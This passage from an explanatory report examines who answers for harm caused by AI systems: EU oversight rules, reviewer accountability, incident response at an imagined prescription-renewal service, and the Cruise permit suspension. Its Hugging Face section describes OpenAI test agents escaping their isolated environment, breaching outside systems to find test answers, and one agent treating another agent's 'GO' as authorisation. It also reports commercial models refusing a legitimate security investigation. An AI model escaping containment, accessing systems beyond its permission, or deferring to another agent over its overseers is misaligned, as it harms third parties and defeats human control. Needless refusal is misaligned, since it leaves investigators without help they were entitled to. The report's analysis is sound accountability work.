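The EU's AI Act covers many more fields than Utah's draft, including hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

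The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Renewal software in France would probably fall under the later date.

Article 14 is less specific than Utah's draft about what counts as oversight. Laux, writing about the original proposal, noted that oversight of a fully automated system might amount to no more than a stop button. Utah's draft would not treat review as meaningful if the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it. The EU's approach allows for systems that act too fast for anyone to check each decision, but it also makes it easier for a deployer to claim that someone was overseeing the system.

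The act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Laux points out that a group of two is too small to gain much from combining judgements, and suggests adding a third person.

Article 14 also doesn't decide who compensates an injured person. A regulator can fine a company that breaks the rule, but that person still needs a claim under product liability or national law. Utah's draft links review to liability by making a company liable as a provider if its system acts without meaningful review.

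### A check on the reviewer's job

Anyone deciding whether a reviewer can fairly answer for an AI system's mistakes can look at four things, in Utah or anywhere else.

| What the reviewer needs | What to find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does a careful review take, and how long do reviewers spend? | Most approvals take a few seconds |
| Information | Can the reviewer see the original evidence as well as the system's summary? | The screen hides the patient's own words |
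| Authority | Can the reviewer reject an output without penalty? | Nobody has rejected one for months |
| A manageable workload | How many cases does each reviewer get, and what happens when the queue grows? | Reviews get shorter on busy days |

Authority includes having a real choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system limited human overseers to six, four, two or only one possible action. An overseer with one option can confirm what the system offers but can't correct it. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight meant to prevent wrongdoing should be designed to give people the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires.

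The imagined service handles about 400 renewals on each of 250 working days. If its medical director reviewed every renewal himself, he would have 72 seconds for each. If a careful review takes five minutes, he could manage 96 a day, and the service would need at least four more physicians for the rest. At $120 an hour, each review would cost $10, while Doctronic charged $4 for a whole renewal at launch. A ten-second glance would cost about 33 cents, so a company competing on price will be tempted to have physicians only glance at renewals and still call that a review.

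A reviewer who has all four things and still approves an obvious mistake should answer for it. If any is missing, the organisation should treat the system as acting alone and accept responsibility for mistakes its reviewer had no fair chance of catching. In the blood-thinner case, the medical director should be responsible for approving a protocol with no rule about signs of bleeding, but not for failing to catch an answer he never saw.

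## Responding when the system causes harm

Some mistakes will get through however carefully an organisation checks its AI system, and the people who discover them will have to act the same day. Suppose a pharmacist calls the imagined renewal service on a Friday afternoon. Three patients on blood thinners have told her their stools are very dark, and all three reported this to the software before it renewed their tablets. The service should take six steps, each of which depends on something it arranged before launch.

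| Step | What the service does | What it needs to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop or narrow the system | Turns off blood-thinner renewals | Someone on duty who can do this without asking permission, and a physician to take over waiting requests |
| 2. Preserve records | Saves the patients' exact words, the model version and its instructions | Logs that staff can't edit, and a way to halt automatic deletion |
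| 3. Tell those affected | Calls patients who may be in danger, then informs the named prescriber and the regulator | Current phone numbers, a named contact at each agency, and a script approved by a physician |
| 4. Check the grant | Compares what the software did with what it was allowed to do | A written grant, and an investigator who did not build or sell the system |
| 5. Compensate | Pays for urgent tests and treatment, then settles larger claims | Insurance or money set aside |
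| 6. Restore, shrink or withdraw authority | Decides what the software may do from now on | Tests the software must pass, and a decision-maker from outside the product team |

The second step is to save records, because a quick repair can destroy evidence. If an engineer corrects the software without saving the old version, nobody can rerun the patients' requests on it to find out what went wrong.

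### The first few hours

A narrow stop delays far fewer patients than a full one. If blood thinners make up 2% of requests, turning off the service for those drugs leaves five or six patients a day waiting for a physician, compared with about 270 if the whole service stops. But a narrow stop is safe only if someone has good reason to think the fault affects no other drugs.

OpenAI missed a chance to stop its agents before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says one of its teams had seen an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not realise how serious this was, and the tests resumed after some repairs. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After an alert of the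 highest severity, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the renewal service, a needless half-hour pause would delay about six renewals.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and cut off its researchers' access to it, which stopped the model without destroying it. Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used a model it ran on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. A hospital would have another reason to do so, because its logs contain patients' medical details.

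Hugging Face told its users about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible or whether any customer data was affected. It advised them to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. In contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, in June, government officials did not learn of it for almost three months, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (Anews, 2026) reports that the warning came in an email to a public mailbox. A list of named contacts would at least have prevented the use of a public mailbox.

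An early warning also has to include instructions. The renewal service should tell patients with dark stools to get emergency care. But a badly worded message could frighten other patients into stopping their blood thinners, and stopping suddenly can cause a stroke.

### Whether the system acted within its grant

Once the patients are safe, the service needs to find out whether it had authorised what the software did, because the remedy depends on the answer.

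| Finding | Example | Remedy for the people affected | What happens to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision within the grant | The software renews a permitted drug for an eligible patient but misjudges an interaction | Correct the decision and compensate for any injury | Improve the software or narrow the drug list |
| An act outside the grant | The software raises a dose | Cancel the order and look for others like it | Stop the software until engineers can enforce the limit |
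| A grant that should never have been made | The person who signed it had no right to delegate prescribing | Have someone with the power to prescribe reconsider every renewal, including the correct ones | Withdraw it, however accurate the software is |

In the pharmacist's case, the grant required the software to refer any new side effect to a human but allowed it to renew tablets for patients who had none. The software recorded "no side effects". An investigator who read only that summary would conclude that the software had made a poor decision within its grant. The patients' own words show that these cases were outside the grant and that the software should not have decided them. The service therefore needs a fixed rule that catches such answers, as well as a model that interprets them more accurately.

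Courts have also found it hard to distinguish human decision-makers' mistakes within their authority from acts outside it. In *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969), a British commission had misread the rules about who qualified for compensation. The House of Lords held that it had acted outside its powers, not just made a mistake within them. English courts now treat nearly every legal error by a public body this way. A deployer can distinguish the two more clearly by asking whether the authority granted to the system, applied to the true facts, allowed the act.

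If the grant of authority was invalid, as with Robodebt, improving the software won't fix the problem. Cancelling all the system's decisions at once could also be dangerous. If the system renewed prescriptions, for example, patients whose renewals were medically correct should keep taking their tablets while a licensed prescriber reviews the renewals.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people share. In mid-July 2026 it discovered that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several of its credentials. It announced the breach on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own AI agents.

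OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained at the time that it had told the models to pursue advanced attacks, made them less likely to refuse, and left off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they escaped and searched Hugging Face for answers to the test.

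OpenAI set the objective and supplied the models, the computing power and the environment that failed to contain them. It had no right to enter Hugging Face's servers, so it could not give an agent that right. Some agents recognised the problem and refused to take part. One hesitated, then took another agent's message, "GO", as authorisation and went ahead. The intrusion did not improve the agents' test scores.

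OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' actions. DeBardeleben agrees that nobody directed each step but argues that human choices defined the episode. OpenAI's own findings support him. It estimates that monitoring it already used on other work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems, but it had not turned that monitoring on for these tests.

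OpenAI disclosed a good deal about the intrusion. A week after its first announcement, it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. In August it published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period included many of the main events, but not the warning signs in May or the Medicare breach in June.

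Hugging Face could have tried to recover the cost of investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its servers. The owners of the four accounts might also have had claims, but none of these claims would have been certain to succeed. Courts often reject negligence claims for financial losses without injury or property damage. The federal hacking law lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it requires intent, and OpenAI could argue that it never meant its agents to leave the test. Hugging Face's cyber insurance might pay instead, as Stewarts points out.

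Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN he did not plan to sue. His company has about 200 employees and lacks both the resources and the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). He also thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation and believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record (*OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

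Delangue asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence research. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI over AI* contrasts this with an approach based on liability and penalties. His requests might do more for the public than a payment to Hugging Face would, but OpenAI could refuse them, unlike a court judgment.

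On September 29 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company from accessing computers without authorisation. The group is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

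The group must first show that the intrusion harmed it, and it argues that it had to divert staff and money to respond. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit. The order the group wants may also be hard to enforce. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers or causing such access. After another escape, OpenAI could say that nobody knew. The group answers that switching off safeguards amounts to wilful blindness. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy should help the group, but no court has yet ruled on the case.

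### How Cruise lost its permits

Hugging Face had never given OpenAI's agents any authority that it could take away, whereas California could suspend the permits it had given to Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

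The next day, Cruise met with officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permits. The DMV later said that Cruise had not shown or mentioned the taxi's second movement to officials, and that the department had learned of it from another agency, according to PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety*. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the crash video several times, according to *California Suspends Cruise’s Robotaxi Permit in Blow to GM* (2023).

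Both accounts may be partly true. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video in meetings with regulators. In three of those meetings, a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing it clearly. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and the staff at the meetings relied on the video instead of telling officials that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

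On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits immediately and indefinitely. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the reasons, including that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so the state had reduced the company's authority without removing all of it. The DMV also told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement.

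The fines came later, and were for what Cruise had reported about the crash:

- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty for withholding information.
- In September 2024 the federal road-safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

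These add up to about $2.1 million, while Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits was probably much more expensive than either. Cruise never reopened its driverless service. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

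An earlier collision suggests how the state might have responded if Cruise had been more candid. After a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the service continued. A human driver caused the first impact in the October crash, so a full account the next day might have led to another temporary cut. The comparison is imperfect because the October crash was worse, with the taxi dragging an injured woman, and because the department also concluded that the cars were unsafe. But a regulator that has to learn about one crash from another agency has good reason to doubt the company's other reports, which it needs to judge whether the cars are safe.

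Reporting errors can be expensive, though. Suppose reporting a serious error would cost the renewal service $1 million in lost fees while its authority was reduced, and hiding it would cost $20 million if the state found out. Hiding the error would then be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery were below 5%. A regulator can change this by getting the logs directly, which makes discovery more likely, or by promising a mild and predictable response to prompt reports. Nolla's agreement partly does the second, because it states in advance what follows a severe adverse event.

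### Deciding whether to restore authority

The renewal service could get its blood-thinner authority back by showing that the repair worked. To be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000, physicians would have to check about 3,000 renewals and find no serious errors. The service handles only about 2,000 blood-thinner renewals a year, so this would take 18 months, longer than its 12-month grant. Invented cases could test the repair faster, but they might miss errors that nobody thought to look for. It may be better to leave blood thinners with physicians and let the software continue with the other drugs.

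OpenAI also resumed its work in stages. By late August it had slowly restarted some research under tighter controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI made that decision itself, whereas Cruise had to satisfy a department that gained nothing from putting the taxis back on the road. The renewal service should also leave the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick restart.

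### What payment cannot repair

Courts usually try to put an injured person in the position they would have been in if the wrong had never happened. That works well when an airline owes a customer the difference between two fares. It does not work for a patient who loses her kidneys, because money can pay for dialysis but can't give back the hours she spends on it. If a patient dies, the payment goes to other people. Repaying the Robodebt money also couldn't undo years of worry.

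Many injured people also want things that money doesn't provide. In *Why Do People Sue Doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action in England. They wanted compensation, but also an explanation, someone to be held accountable, and assurance that the same thing would not happen to anyone else. They were satisfied with fewer than 15% of the explanations they had received.

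Explaining mistakes openly may also reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Apologies alone seem to do less. Many US states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, to encourage apologies and reduce lawsuits. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who don't perform surgery, perhaps because patients learned from the apology that something had gone wrong.

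An opaque system can't be fully explained, but many of a patient's questions are about people. The renewal service may never learn why its model misread "very dark", but it can still tell the patient who approved a protocol with no rule about bleeding, whether pharmacists had complained before, and what has changed since. Delangue wanted similar information from OpenAI. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of his interview, he asks to see the engineers' instructions to the agents and the steps the agents took, so that people can tell whether the mistake was human or the AI's.

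Someone also has to give the explanation and answer questions about it. On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for the intrusions into government websites, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). He said, "That should not have happened. We also should have handled our response better." A language model could have written that apology, but the inquiry could question Kwon about it, and he can lose his reputation or his job if the company breaks its promises.

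The person who answers for the harm should have had power over the decision. If the renewal service sent the physician whose name was on the prescription to apologise, the patient would be talking to someone who had never seen her answer and might be unable to change the software. The executive who approved the grant could tell her why the service took the risk and promise to change it.
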